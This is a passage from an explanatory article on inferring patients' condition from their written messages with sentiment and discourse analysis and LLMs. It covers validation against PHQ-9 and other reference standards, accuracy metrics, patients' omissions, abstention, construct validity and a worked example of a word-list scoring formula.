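# Reading Patients' Condition from Their Messages: Sentiment and Discourse Analysis in Health AI

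## What patient messages are and what software tries to read from them

Sentiment and discourse analysis of patient messages uses software to infer how ill or well people are from the way they write. A patient message is any text that a patient writes to a clinician, a care team, a counsellor or a health chatbot. Clinicians have always read such texts for more than their literal content, and a nurse who knows a patient well can often tell from two lines that something is wrong. Health systems now want software to do some of this reading because patients write far more than staff can read that closely. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can label, score or answer a message by following plain-language instructions, have also made it cheap to process every message before a person opens it.

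### Where patients write, and who reads it

Patients send most of their routine messages through patient portals, the secure websites and apps where they also see test results and book visits. In a study published in JAMA in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health counted 1.34 billion patient-written messages since 2020 in the records of US hospitals and clinics that use Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports from the same study that the average active patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Office visits also rose, by 17%, so the messages were in addition to visits.

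That average includes many patients who sent no messages. In the first three months of 2025, only 30% of active patients wrote anything, but those who did sent messages at more than twice the rate of senders in 2020. Women wrote more than men, and patients in the least socially vulnerable quartile wrote more than those in the most vulnerable. A system that works from messages therefore has no data on most patients in a given quarter, and the patients it misses are not a random sample.

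Many portal messages have little to do with symptoms. *Unsupervised Large Language Models to Identify Topics* (2025) analysed 2.28 million messages to one cancer centre and found that scheduling was the most common topic across departments, while symptoms and health concerns came second or third. Rahat, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Patient Portal Usage and Implications*, classed a third of 370,498 messages to a medical centre serving a rural population as information seeking; the median wait for a reply was 10.6 hours. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages*, found that threads were short, with a median of two messages, in most cases a question and an answer, among more than 5 million messages from the Mayo Clinic between 2010 and 2017. The patient addresses one clinician, but at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania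 health system, other clinicians and office staff may also open and answer the message, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*.

In text-based therapy, the messages are the treatment itself, and they form a much denser record. Client and therapist write to each other over weeks, each when it suits them. *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with video sessions in 850 adults with depression. Therapists answered messages within 15 minutes to 14 hours, and by week five about the same share of patients had improved substantially in both groups (28.9% with messages, 27.7% with video). Therapists on Talkspace, a US company that sells this kind of therapy, review messages and reply at least once each working day, according to *Gender Differences in Trajectories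 of Depressive Symptoms Among Talkspace Clients*. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026) studied 6,229 Talkspace clients who sent 759,706 messages in about nine weeks. That is roughly 120 messages per client, most of them to a single therapist, whereas a portal patient might write two or three in a year.

People who contact a crisis line write to a stranger, who should reply within minutes. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national service, received 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million web chats between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Texts grew fastest, by about 260% from July 2022 to September 2025, compared with 23% for chats and 87% for calls, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office.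 Trained volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a separate nonprofit, handled more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025 (Crisis Text Line, 2026).

Often no human reads the messages people send to health chatbots. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about health care each week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number above 300 million, though the two counts may define a health question differently. People ask what a lab result means, how to prepare for an appointment, and what the doctor meant. Some hospitals offer their own chatbots. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese public hospital with a chatbot that invited patients to describe their symptoms before a visit. Of the patients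 offered the chatbot, 17% used it.

### One message, two readings

Suppose a patient with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs, sends this invented portal message:

> Thanks so much for the new tablets, they're great! I'm sleeping in the chair now, which is quite cosy. Do I still need to come on Friday?

Sentiment analysis tries to identify the emotional tone of a text. It usually produces a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative the wording is. The tools range from word lists to LLMs, and nearly all of them would score this message as clearly positive because it contains "thanks", "great", "cosy" and an exclamation mark, and no complaints.

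Discourse analysis is the study of how a text or conversation is organised, including who asks, who answers, in what order, and how statements connect. In this message, the patient opens with thanks, gives an opinion of the tablets, mentions sleep, and ends with a question that leans towards the answer "no". The remark about sleep is the only new clinical information. The patient doesn't ask about it or explain it, so a hurried reader will answer the final question and overlook it. When a failing heart lets fluid back up, people often cannot breathe lying flat, so moving from bed to a chair to sleep is a classic warning sign.

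Discourse analysis does better here because it can show that a new fact appears in the middle of the message without explanation. But recognizing that the fact is alarming takes medical knowledge and the patient's diagnosis, and neither is in the text.

### From words to a decision about care

Getting from that message to a useful action takes several inferences. Software estimates the emotion the words express. Someone then infers the emotion the writer feels, and from that the condition state, meaning how ill or well the patient is at one time. A series of condition states makes a trajectory, the change over time, which is supposed to inform a decision about care. Many products go straight from the sentiment score to the decision, which makes the steps between them easy to forget.

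A message's words can mislead about the emotion it expresses. If the patient had written "great, more tablets", "great" would carry the opposite tone. Medical vocabulary can also mislead a general sentiment tool. *Using natural language processing to explore differences in healthcare professionals’ language* lists "poor control" and "severe episode" among phrases that such a tool may score as emotional when the writer is only describing a disease. The label also depends on whose reaction the tool is supposed to capture. Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes*, had LLMs judge the same hospital notes from the perspectives of a physician, a general reader and the patient. The physician and general labels were mostly neutral, while the patient labels were more evenly spread.

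The emotion in a message may not be what the writer feels, either. Patients are polite to doctors they depend on, and some act cheerful to avoid being a nuisance. The writer may also not be the patient. Rahat and colleagues found that care partners wrote about 55 to 60% of the messages for patients with Alzheimer's disease or dementia, against 5% for other patients. If a daughter typed the message about the chair, the cheerful tone is hers. Some of the variation in tone may also come from schooling and ease of expression, a possibility raised in *Analysing Emotional Well-Being in Cancer Patients*, which compares the tone of patients' free text with their scores on an anxiety and depression scale.

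Even if the patient really is delighted, the heart is still failing, so the link from feeling to condition state breaks. The same link breaks in the other direction when a healthy patient writes, "This is the third time you have billed me for the same scan and I am furious." The earlier links hold, since both the words and the writer are angry, but the writer is not ill. The link should be strongest in depression and anxiety, where low mood is part of the condition. Even there, Vartiainen and colleagues found it loose. Clients whose writing was more positive than other clients' had fewer symptoms on all 13 scoring tools, but the association was several times weaker when the researchers compared each client with that client's own average.

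A single message also shows the patient's condition at one point in time at most. The word "now" suggests that sleeping in the chair is new. If this patient has slept in a chair for ten years because of a bad back, nothing has changed, but only older messages or the medical record can show that. Even when every earlier step is right, the decision can still be wrong. The clinic may have examined the patient yesterday and already changed the dose, or the decline may be expected in someone who has chosen care at home over another hospital admission.

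### Who wants the signal

The people who buy or build these systems want different decisions from them, and the differences affect which of the broken links matter most.

Screening means looking for a condition in people who are writing about something else, such as depression in cancer patients. Screeners need to know the state of that condition but often not how it has changed over time, since the next step is usually a questionnaire or a call.

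Routing, or triage, means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. Software was used for this before the current interest in LLMs. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a model that, in 2017, read texters' opening messages and moved those at highest risk up the queue. When one texter wrote of having just taken an overdose, the model put that message first, and a counsellor answered within 20 seconds. The 988 line, by contrast, sent texts to a local centre by area code and chats by zip code as of March 2026, regardless of what the person had written. Clinics are drawn to routing as a way to manage their inboxes, but *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders* describes many of the new approaches to this, including AI-assisted ones, as still in early stages. AJMC reported that a JAMA editorial published alongside the portal study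 called on health systems to evaluate AI drafting and triage before adopting them widely.

Therapy companies and researchers want to use messages to monitor treatment. Talkspace sends its clients questionnaires about every three weeks, while messages may arrive daily, so a usable signal in the text would provide information between questionnaires. Monitoring depends most on the trajectory link, for which the evidence from Talkspace is weakest.

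Chatbot developers want to adjust the chatbot's reply to the patient's condition. OpenAI trains its models to recognise when someone may need urgent care, and physicians help test whether the models escalate appropriately. If a model misreads a message, its reply reaches the patient without anyone checking it, and replies do affect care. In the hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot nearly always attached cautions when it mentioned medicines, and patients with access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription.

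### Checking the inference: the PHQ-9 and five measures

Researchers test the software's inferences against a reference standard, an outside measure such as a diagnosis, an event or a questionnaire. In mental health the usual choice is the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. Patients rate from 0 to 3 how often each symptom has bothered them over the last two weeks, for a total between 0 and 27. Pullmann and colleagues admitted people who scored 10 or more to their trial and counted a score below 5 as remission. The PHQ-8, which Talkspace uses, leaves out the item on suicidal thoughts.

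The PHQ-9 is a patient-reported outcome measure, a validated questionnaire on which patients rate their own symptoms, so someone who plays down their symptoms in messages may do the same on the form. It would also not help with the patient in the chair, for whom the sensible reference standard is something like a hospital admission or an examination.

A hypothetical clinic gives the PHQ-9 to 1,000 patients and uses software to sort their messages into three score bands, where a high score is meant to indicate depression.

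| Software's score | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Middle | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Low | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the people the clinic screens, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If the clinic flags only the high band, sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 60 of 150, or 40%. Lowering the cut-off to flag the middle band as well, with the same software, raises sensitivity to 90% but lowers specificity to 60% and positive predictive value to 20%. If the condition were rarer, positive predictive value would be lower at the same sensitivity and specificity.

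AUC ("area under the curve") summarises the scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, 60% of cases are in the high band and 90% of non-cases are below it, so 54% of all possible pairs have a high-band case and a lower-scoring non-case. Another 18% pair a middle-band case with a low-band non-case. In a further 21%, both patients are in the same band, and these ties count half by convention. The AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.105, or about 0.83. That would look respectable in a paper, even though the same software's flags were wrong 60% or 80% of the time.

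Machine-learning researchers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Some papers report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, which can be high even for a useless tool. Software that flagged nobody in the invented clinic would be 90% accurate. Morsy and colleagues had the same problem with real labels. Their annotators marked 99 of 165 notes as neutral, so a tool that always answered "neutral" would have been 60% accurate.

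Crisis Text Line wrote that its 2017 model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, which is a sensitivity. The same account has no figure for how many of the texters the model moved up the queue were not at that risk, so nobody can work out the positive predictive value.

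## Choosing what to infer and checking that the text contains it

The sensitivity and positive predictive value in the clinic example depend on the PHQ-9 being right. If psychiatrists had interviewed the same 1,000 patients, some would have been classified differently, and the same flags would have produced different figures. So before scoring messages, researchers have to choose which outside measure will count as the right answer and check whether patients write enough about the target for a person or software to infer it.

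### Where the right answers come from

Researchers have often picked a reference standard because it was easy to get. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 papers from 2013 to 2018. Of these, 27 had people read and label the posts, 25 relied on the communities or hashtags a person used, 17 searched for users who stated their own diagnosis or symptoms, 14 gave people a questionnaire, and only one used diagnosis codes from medical records. Many papers combined two methods, but 33 accepted the first label without further checks, and none discussed which standard suited the condition being studied.

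Human labels are popular because they need only the text and a reader. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well such labels match the writer's own account. They had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 28 options. Six strangers and five LLMs then labelled each post from the same list. Both strangers and LLMs agreed poorly with the writers, though the LLMs did better. The average F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.40 for the LLMs, 0.32 for strangers who matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for strangers who differed on at least two of these.

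Hiring more readers wouldn't fix this, because their labels record how a text comes across, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict readers' judgments. Every reader would probably mark the message about sleeping in the chair as positive, and a model that agreed with all of them would get a perfect score while misjudging the patient's condition.

Readers also disagree with each other. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a human annotator labeled 74 of 150 tweets as showing depressive symptoms, and a language model labeled 38. After the first author reviewed the disagreements, the count was 50. The human and the model agreed on 64% of the tweets, but two raters who said "yes" at those rates would agree on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible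 agreement above chance. Here it is (64 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Questionnaire answers at least come from the patient. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used them in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* to get one of the best results so far on typed text. They work at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, and they had PHQ-9 scores from 3,953 users who filled in the form before their first chat. Their model estimated a user's PHQ-9 score from the first week of conversation, with an average error of about 4 points out of 27, an AUC of 0.88 at the usual cut-off of 10, and a correlation of 0.67 with the real score. Earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages, which mention symptoms much less, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.39.

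The same study shows what can go wrong with questionnaires. Only some users complete them, and 82% of those who did scored 10 or more, so the model saw few people who were well. It put just 1 of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band. Of the users it placed above the cut-off, 91% belonged there, but flagging everybody would have been right 80% of the time. Some answers also looked careless. About 7% of users gave the same answer to every item, and an LLM audit found that 10% of the transcripts directly contradicted the questionnaire. The audit assumes that the chat is right and the form is wrong, which nobody checked with the users. Psychiatrists who reviewed similar mismatches for *DepressLLM* (2025) found problems with both the texts and the scores. Some stories contained too little to judge mood, while some PHQ-9 scores seemed to reflect bodily symptoms or a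 writer who played down sadness that was plain in the text.

Missing questionnaires also bias the data. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better. A system trained on the remaining forms therefore learns from data that overrepresent patients who improved.

A model can also agree closely with a questionnaire because the text it reads already contains the answers. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, interviewed 110 people at a university twice. One interview went through the official criteria for depression in ten questions, and the other covered the person's life history, including work, relationships, sleep and health. LLMs that read the diagnostic interview predicted its score almost perfectly, and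 did less well from the life history. But the participants had also filled in a separate PHQ-9, and both sets of predictions matched that form equally well, with a correlation of about 0.54. The extra accuracy on the diagnostic interview came from reading answers to the same questions that produced the score, which psychologists call criterion contamination. A health chatbot that asks "Have you felt down in the last two weeks?" and then predicts the PHQ-9 from the reply has the same problem. It may be a pleasant way to fill in the form, but a good result is little evidence of how well it would read an ordinary message.

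Diagnosis codes are already in the medical record, so they take no extra work to collect. A code shows that a clinician once diagnosed the condition, but not how severe it is this week. Patients whom nobody has assessed count as healthy, so if software correctly detects depression in one of them, the evaluation counts an error. Codes therefore suit questions about a patient's history better than questions about the present.

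Later events, such as a hospital admission, are harder to dispute, but they are rare and depend on what the clinic does. If a nurse reads the message about the chair and raises the dose, the patient may stay out of hospital, and the evaluation records a false alarm. Some events are themselves human judgements. In the second study in Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), *Text Psychometrics*, the event was a call to emergency services, and crisis counsellors and their supervisors based that decision partly on the same conversation the software was reading.

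Diagnoses that people announce online are the weakest of these standards for clinical use. Chancellor and De Choudhury cite schizophrenia research suggesting that such methods may partly identify people who are interested in mental illness, only some of whom have a diagnosis. The comparison groups contain errors too. In 23 of the 75 papers, they came from randomly chosen users. Some of these users presumably had the condition but never posted about it, and such patients are the ones a clinic would most like software to find.

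### What patients leave out

When a text-based score disagrees with its reference standard, either the software misread the text or the text did not contain the answer. The second is a problem of observability, which is whether a target can be recovered from the text alone. Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, designed a study at Stanford to distinguish between these two causes.

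The researchers used transcripts of 439 medical visits, 134 hours in all, with three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. In 245 of the ear, nose and throat visits, the patient had filled in at least one questionnaire, typically just before seeing the doctor. These patients completed 273 questionnaires: 166 about voice problems, 59 about swallowing and 48 about cough. Each has ten items, such as "I feel left out of conversations because of my voice", with answers from 0 (never) to 4 (always). They had GPT-5 read each transcript and score the same ten items. It had to support every score with word-for-word quotes of at most 20 words, and give no score if the transcript contained nothing relevant.

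GPT-5 gave no score for 63% of the 2,730 items. The gaps followed a rough pattern. Patients often talked about concrete difficulties, such as making themselves heard, coughing when they lay down or struggling to swallow solid food. They seldom mentioned feeling handicapped by their voice, being embarrassed about a cough, or whether they still enjoyed eating. In many visits they also didn't mention pain on swallowing, though it is an obvious symptom. Patients had usually just reported all this on a form, so some may have seen no reason to repeat it. If so, the study overstates how much people leave out.

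For the remaining 1,010 or so items, agreement with the patients' own answers was moderate. The average gap was 1.0 point, which is the distance between "sometimes" and "almost always". The weighted kappa was 0.51. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale where 3 is a near miss for 4 and 0 is a disaster. The quadratic version that the Stanford team used squares each gap between the two scores and averages the squares. It then compares that average with the one that results from pairing the same scores at random:

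weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average ÷ random average)

Suppose a patient answers five items 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that answers 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 gets two exactly right, but its misses are small and its weighted kappa is 0.87. A model that answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 gets four right, but its one large miss lowers its kappa to 0.20. The Stanford figure of 0.51 means that GPT-5's squared gaps were about half as large as random pairing would produce.

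GPT-5 also gave lower scores than the patients did, by 0.39 points on average and by 0.70 for cough. A clinic that relied on GPT-5's scores would think patients were better off than they said they were.

To find out whether GPT-5 was misreading the transcripts, an author spent about 13 hours checking 120 items against them. An item passed if the transcript contained evidence for GPT-5's score or, where GPT-5 had abstained, lacked enough evidence for any score. All 120 items passed, but the scores among them agreed with the patients' own answers no better than before, with a weighted kappa of 0.47. So at least part of the disagreement comes from what patients did and didn't say, and a better model reading the same transcripts would not remove that part.

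This check is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer judged answers that GPT-5 had already proposed. A patient who says "my voice goes sometimes" reasonably supports a 2, but a generous reviewer might also accept a 1 or a 3. Having a second person score the transcripts without seeing GPT-5's answers would have shown how much of the error comes from vague language. The questionnaire results also rest on at most three specialists in one field. The team had no corrected transcripts, so words that the recording software transcribed incorrectly may look like symptoms that nobody mentioned.

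GPT-5 scored much higher on a different task. It divided each visit into phases, such as history, physical exam, plan and closing, and the reviewer judged 94.8% of 212 phases to have the right label and times. It also extracted questions, and 99 of 100 sampled were real questions. Dividing visits into phases made it possible to see that clinicians asked most of the questions during the history and the exam, while patients asked most of them once the clinician began explaining things. But the 94.8% doesn't measure the same thing as the kappa of 0.51. The reviewer checked phases against the transcript, and by that kind of check GPT-5's questionnaire scores were 100% right. The transcript is enough to settle what the phases were because they are part of the conversation, but the questionnaire scores depend on things like how a patient's throat feels, which only the patient could report.

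Written messages are probably harder in one respect, because a doctor who needs to know about swallowing can ask, while a portal patient often sends one message and gets one answer. Chatbot conversations may be easier, since the Ash users had typically exchanged 80 messages in their first week, many about their symptoms. Observability is likely to vary this much between channels, so builders should measure it in the channel where their system will run.

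### When the software should give no score

The researchers' instructions allowed the Stanford model to abstain. Without that option, a model has to score symptoms that never came up. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports that, for people at high risk of schizophrenia, the LLM tended to score a symptom too low when an open interview never touched on it, most noticeably for mood symptoms and for symptoms such as hallucinations.

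The wording of the rule also matters. A single sentence about how to treat symptoms the patient didn't mention can change the outcome for a quarter of patients. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automatic raters, and ran them all on the same 189 interviews. One prompt told the model to count only symptoms the person had explicitly reported, which cut the typical share of people flagged as depressed by 27 percentage points. This may have been an improvement, since many of the raters flagged far too many people.

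Abstaining can do harm that an accuracy figure doesn't show. Lin tried a rule under which the system decided only when at least 80% of the raters agreed, after correcting the raters with 40 known cases. The rule kept 71% of participants, and accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. Most of the gain came from leaving out people who were hard to classify, who were disproportionately depressed. The system still decided 82 of the 104 cases that were negative on the questionnaire, but only 24 of the 45 that were positive. The rule works well if the other 21 get a phone call or a PHQ-9, but if nobody follows up, the system has missed nearly half of the people it was built to find.

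### Does the score measure what its name says?

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. A company can call a number a "depression score" based on one AUC. Low and colleagues object that no psychologist would publish a questionnaire on so little evidence. They review the checks that questionnaire designers use and show how to apply them to text. Five of these matter most for patient messages. The examples in the table are invented and concern software that scores depression.

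| Property | What it requires | Example with patient messages |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The score responds to the full range of ways people express the condition | It picks up "I can't face the shower" and "food tastes of nothing" as well as "I'm depressed" |
| Criterion validity | The score matches an accepted outside measure | Patients with high scores also reach 10 or more on a PHQ-9 that week |
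| Convergent validity | The score goes along with measures of related things | Patients with high scores also report more anxiety on a separate form |
| Discriminant validity | The score does not go along with unrelated things | A patient's score doesn't rise because of a long message or a complaint about a bill |
| Test-retest reliability | The score stays about the same when the patient does | A stable patient who writes on Monday and again on Thursday gets similar scores |

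Criterion validity can also be tested by comparing a score with an earlier or later event, such as a past diagnosis or a subsequent suicide attempt. Low and colleagues regard convergent and discriminant validity as weaker evidence because neither measure has to be a gold standard, and two bad measures can agree with each other.

Text scores tend to look worst on discriminant validity. When Lin compared the 880 raters with a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress, only 4% tracked depression significantly better than they tracked trauma symptoms. But the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in that group, so the data could hardly have shown a difference. More worryingly, people who talked more were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. A builder can test for this in messages by checking whether the score still follows message length after accounting for the questionnaire.

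Test-retest reliability poses a different difficulty because patients change between messages, and tracking that change is a separate problem. But the software should at least give consistent results for the same text. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points, even though the interviews and questions were the same. Most of the raters gave internally consistent scores across the eight symptoms, but this consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. A model can give all eight items similar scores based on one general impression of a person, even if that impression is wrong.

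Content validity gets the least attention, so Low and colleagues built a test for it. They took conversations from Crisis Text Line, each with the counsellor's note of what it was about, and had several kinds of software recognise 13 issues, including suicide, bullying and eating problems. They first ran the usual test, which measures AUC, on a set of conversations for each issue, half about that issue and half about something else. Then they gave the same software short lists of words and phrases that every clinician on a panel had rated as highly typical of an issue, such as "anorexia" for eating problems, and counted how many it caught.

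| Method | AUC on conversations | Obvious phrases caught, average | Obvious phrases caught, worst issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General word list (LIWC), 4,000 training conversations | 0.82 | 77% | 40% |
| Word list for suicide risk, 4,000 training conversations | 0.86 | 99% | 91% |
| Similarity to one typical phrase, no training | 0.82 | 51% | 16% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases, no training | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
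| Gemma 7B, a small open LLM, no training | 0.82 | 91% | 50% |
| Gemma 2B, a smaller one, no training | 0.61 | 92% | 40% |

Four of these methods have the same AUC, but one of them misses half of the phrases that any clinician would recognise. This can happen because a phrase that is rare in the test conversations barely affects the AUC, however obvious it is.

The phrases in the test came from the suicide-risk word list, so the two methods that use many of them were bound to do well. The test also counts only hits, so software that flagged everything would score 100%. Gemma 2B seems to come close to this, since it caught 92% of the phrases but had an AUC not far above guessing. A builder who copies the test should add phrases that ought not to trigger the software, such as "my sister had anorexia" or "I'm not depressed". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old models by now, each had an AUC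 of 0.91 on public Reddit posts. They caught 94% and 91% of the phrases, respectively.

### What a questionnaire can miss

So far, researchers have mostly used questionnaires to check what they infer from text. Some psychologists think they should do the reverse. A questionnaire reduces a state of mind to a few ticks, and a tick for "sad" looks the same after a funeral as in a depressive illness, whereas a sentence about the funeral would tell the two apart.

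In *Language or rating scales based classifications of emotions* (Sikström, Nicolai and colleagues, 2024), 348 people wrote about an experience of depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony. Other people read the stories, described the emotion in five words and filled in four standard rating scales, including the PHQ-9. A simple statistical model identified the emotion correctly 62% of the time from the five words and 33% of the time from the rating scales. Guessing would give 25%. A companion study, *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states* (Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues, 2024), found 64% accuracy for words and 44% for rating scales.

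The advantage of words over scales lay in telling similar states apart. With the scales, the model identified 91% of the stories about depression, against 75% with the words, but it identified none of the stories about anxiety because it classified nearly all the negative stories as depression. Telling similar states apart matters more to a clinic that has to choose between treatments than to one that wants to know which patients are doing badly.

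Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, changed people's moods experimentally so that they did not have to treat one measure of mood as the standard for judging another. They sent volunteers at random to a church, a shopping mall or a park, or showed them a video of one, and asked how they felt before and after. They then tested whether they could tell from the answers which place each person had visited or seen. Among online volunteers, written descriptions and a 20-item mood scale did almost equally well (AUC 0.74 and 0.72). When the researchers applied the same models to people who had visited the places in person, the AUC was 0.67 for the descriptions and 0.39, worse than chance, for the scale. Removing words that might identify the place barely changed the result for the descriptions.

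There is less evidence from patients. *Precise language responses versus easy rating scales* cites a study in which text and rating scales together matched a diagnostic interview for depression and anxiety much better than scales alone, but adds that the claim needs more research. Bång's team excluded anyone whose answers to two screening questions suggested depression. In all of these experiments, the researchers asked for the text, for example by telling people to describe their feelings in five phrases, whereas a patient requesting a repeat prescription has no such prompt to write about feelings. Free text also suits some people better than others. Stories by people who have trouble identifying and describing their emotions (alexithymia) were harder to classify from words (55% correct, against 68% for other writers), and the gap was just as large with rating scales.

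The experiments give good reason to ask patients an open question alongside the form, but they do not show that software can find the same information in messages patients wrote for other reasons.

### Four decisions to write down first

A builder can work out most of this on one page before choosing a model. For example, a clinic might want to detect worsening heart failure from portal messages.

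1. Name the target, including the patients, the period and the decision that depends on it. "Distress" or "wellbeing" won't do. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the papers on anxiety defined whether they meant a disorder, a symptom or a passing feeling. Here the target could be "heart failure that has worsened in the past week, in patients we already treat for it, so that a nurse can ring them the same day".

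2. Choose the reference standard and write down its errors. Hospital admissions would miss every patient whom the clinic helped in time. A nurse's assessment by phone within two days of the message is better, provided that the nurse hasn't seen the software's score. The nurse also has to ring a random sample of patients whom the software did not flag, or nobody will ever learn what it missed.

3. List the evidence that a patient would have to write, and check how often it appears. For heart failure this includes breathlessness on the stairs, swollen ankles, sudden weight gain and sleeping upright. Then have two clinicians read messages from patients who did turn out to be getting worse. If only a third of those messages contain anything on the list, software that looks for such evidence will find about a third of the cases at best, and a stronger model won't help. The clinic would do better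 to send these patients a short weekly form.

4. Decide when the system must abstain, and what happens next. "No evidence in the text" has to be a separate answer from "no symptoms". The Stanford instructions are a good starting point, since a score without a word-for-word quote doesn't count. The system should also abstain when it cannot tell whether the patient or a relative is writing, or whether a symptom is new. The clinic should then publish the share of messages without a score next to the accuracy, because Stanford's kappa of 0.51 describes only 37% of the items. Each abstention also needs an owner. For the patient in the chair, that could be a nurse who writes back to ask, "Can you still sleep lying flat?"

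## Scoring the tone of a single message

Many systems start by scoring the tone of each message, which gives the clinic something to compare. Most tools score only how pleasant or unpleasant the wording is, which psychologists call valence. "I'm exhausted" and "I'm terrified" may therefore get similar scores, although a nurse would react to them differently.

Builders can use a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or an LLM that follows written instructions. This invented message is awkward for all of them:

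> My scan came back negative and I'm so relieved, but the pain is killing me.

The good news arrives in a word that usually means something bad, and the complaint is a figure of speech.

### Word lists

A word list gives each word a fixed weight, and the software adds up the weights of the words it finds in a message. People usually assign the weights. For VADER, a widely used list, *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* recommends that anyone who adds a word have ten people rate it independently.

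Better tools also adjust for nearby words. One of them is sentimentr, a free package for the R statistics language that researchers at the Mayo Clinic have used. Its default list has 11,710 entries, according to R Documentation's *Combined Jockers & Rinker Polarity Lookup Table*. The package's manual page, R Documentation's *Polarity Score (Sentiment Analysis)*, gives a formula that comes down to two steps:

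adjusted weight = w × (1 + a + d) × (−1)^(2 + n)

sentence score = sum of the adjusted weights ÷ √(number of words)

Here w is the word's weight in the list. The term a adds 0.8 for each intensifier, such as "really", and d subtracts 0.8 for each softening word, such as "hardly", but never goes below −1. The term n is 1 if the number of negating words, such as "not", is odd, and 0 otherwise; a value of 1 flips the sign. The search for these words covers up to five words before the scored word and two after, and stops at a comma, colon or semicolon. Dividing by the square root of the sentence length keeps long sentences from getting extreme scores just because they have more words.

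"Good" has a weight of 0.75, so "really good" scores 0.75 × 1.8 ÷ √2, or 0.95, and "not good" scores −0.53. If an intensifier follows a negation, the package treats it as a softener, so "not really good" scores only −0.09. That seems about right for English, where "not really good" is milder than "not good".

Suppose each of the four emotional words in the scan message has a weight of 0.75, the same size as "good" and "bad". This package does not treat "so" as an intensifier.

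| Word | Weight | Adjustment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | −0.75 | none | −0.75 |
| relieved | +0.75 | none | +0.75 |
| pain | −0.75 | × 2.25, because "but" comes before it | −1.69 |
| killing | −0.75 | × 2.25, because "but" comes before it | −1.69 |

The contributions add up to −3.375. The sentence has 15 words, so the score is −3.375 ÷ √15, or −0.87, which is strongly negative. The scan result lowered the score, which would have been −0.68 if the list had left out "negative".

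The manual gives the default setting for the "but" multiplier as 0.85 in one place and 0.25 in another. Someone following its description by hand would multiply by 1.85 or 1.25, giving the message a score of −0.72 or −0.48. The source code for sentimentr's *Polarity Score (Sentiment Analysis)* uses 0.25 but adds 1 twice, making the multiplier 2.25, and only that figure reproduces the example scores that the package's developer published. Anyone reimplementing the method in another language should check their version against those examples.

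Punctuation also affects the score, and patients typing on a phone leave out a lot of commas. Without the comma after "relieved", the package detects "but" just after that word and reduces the word's contribution almost to zero, which lowers the message's score to −1.06.

Questions cause a similar problem. By default "Is that bad?" scores −0.43, though the patient may only want information. The manual suggests that questions in ordinary dialogue are less likely to carry emotion, and a setting lets the builder score them as zero. That is probably the better choice for portal messages, many of which are questions.

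### A classifier trained on labelled messages

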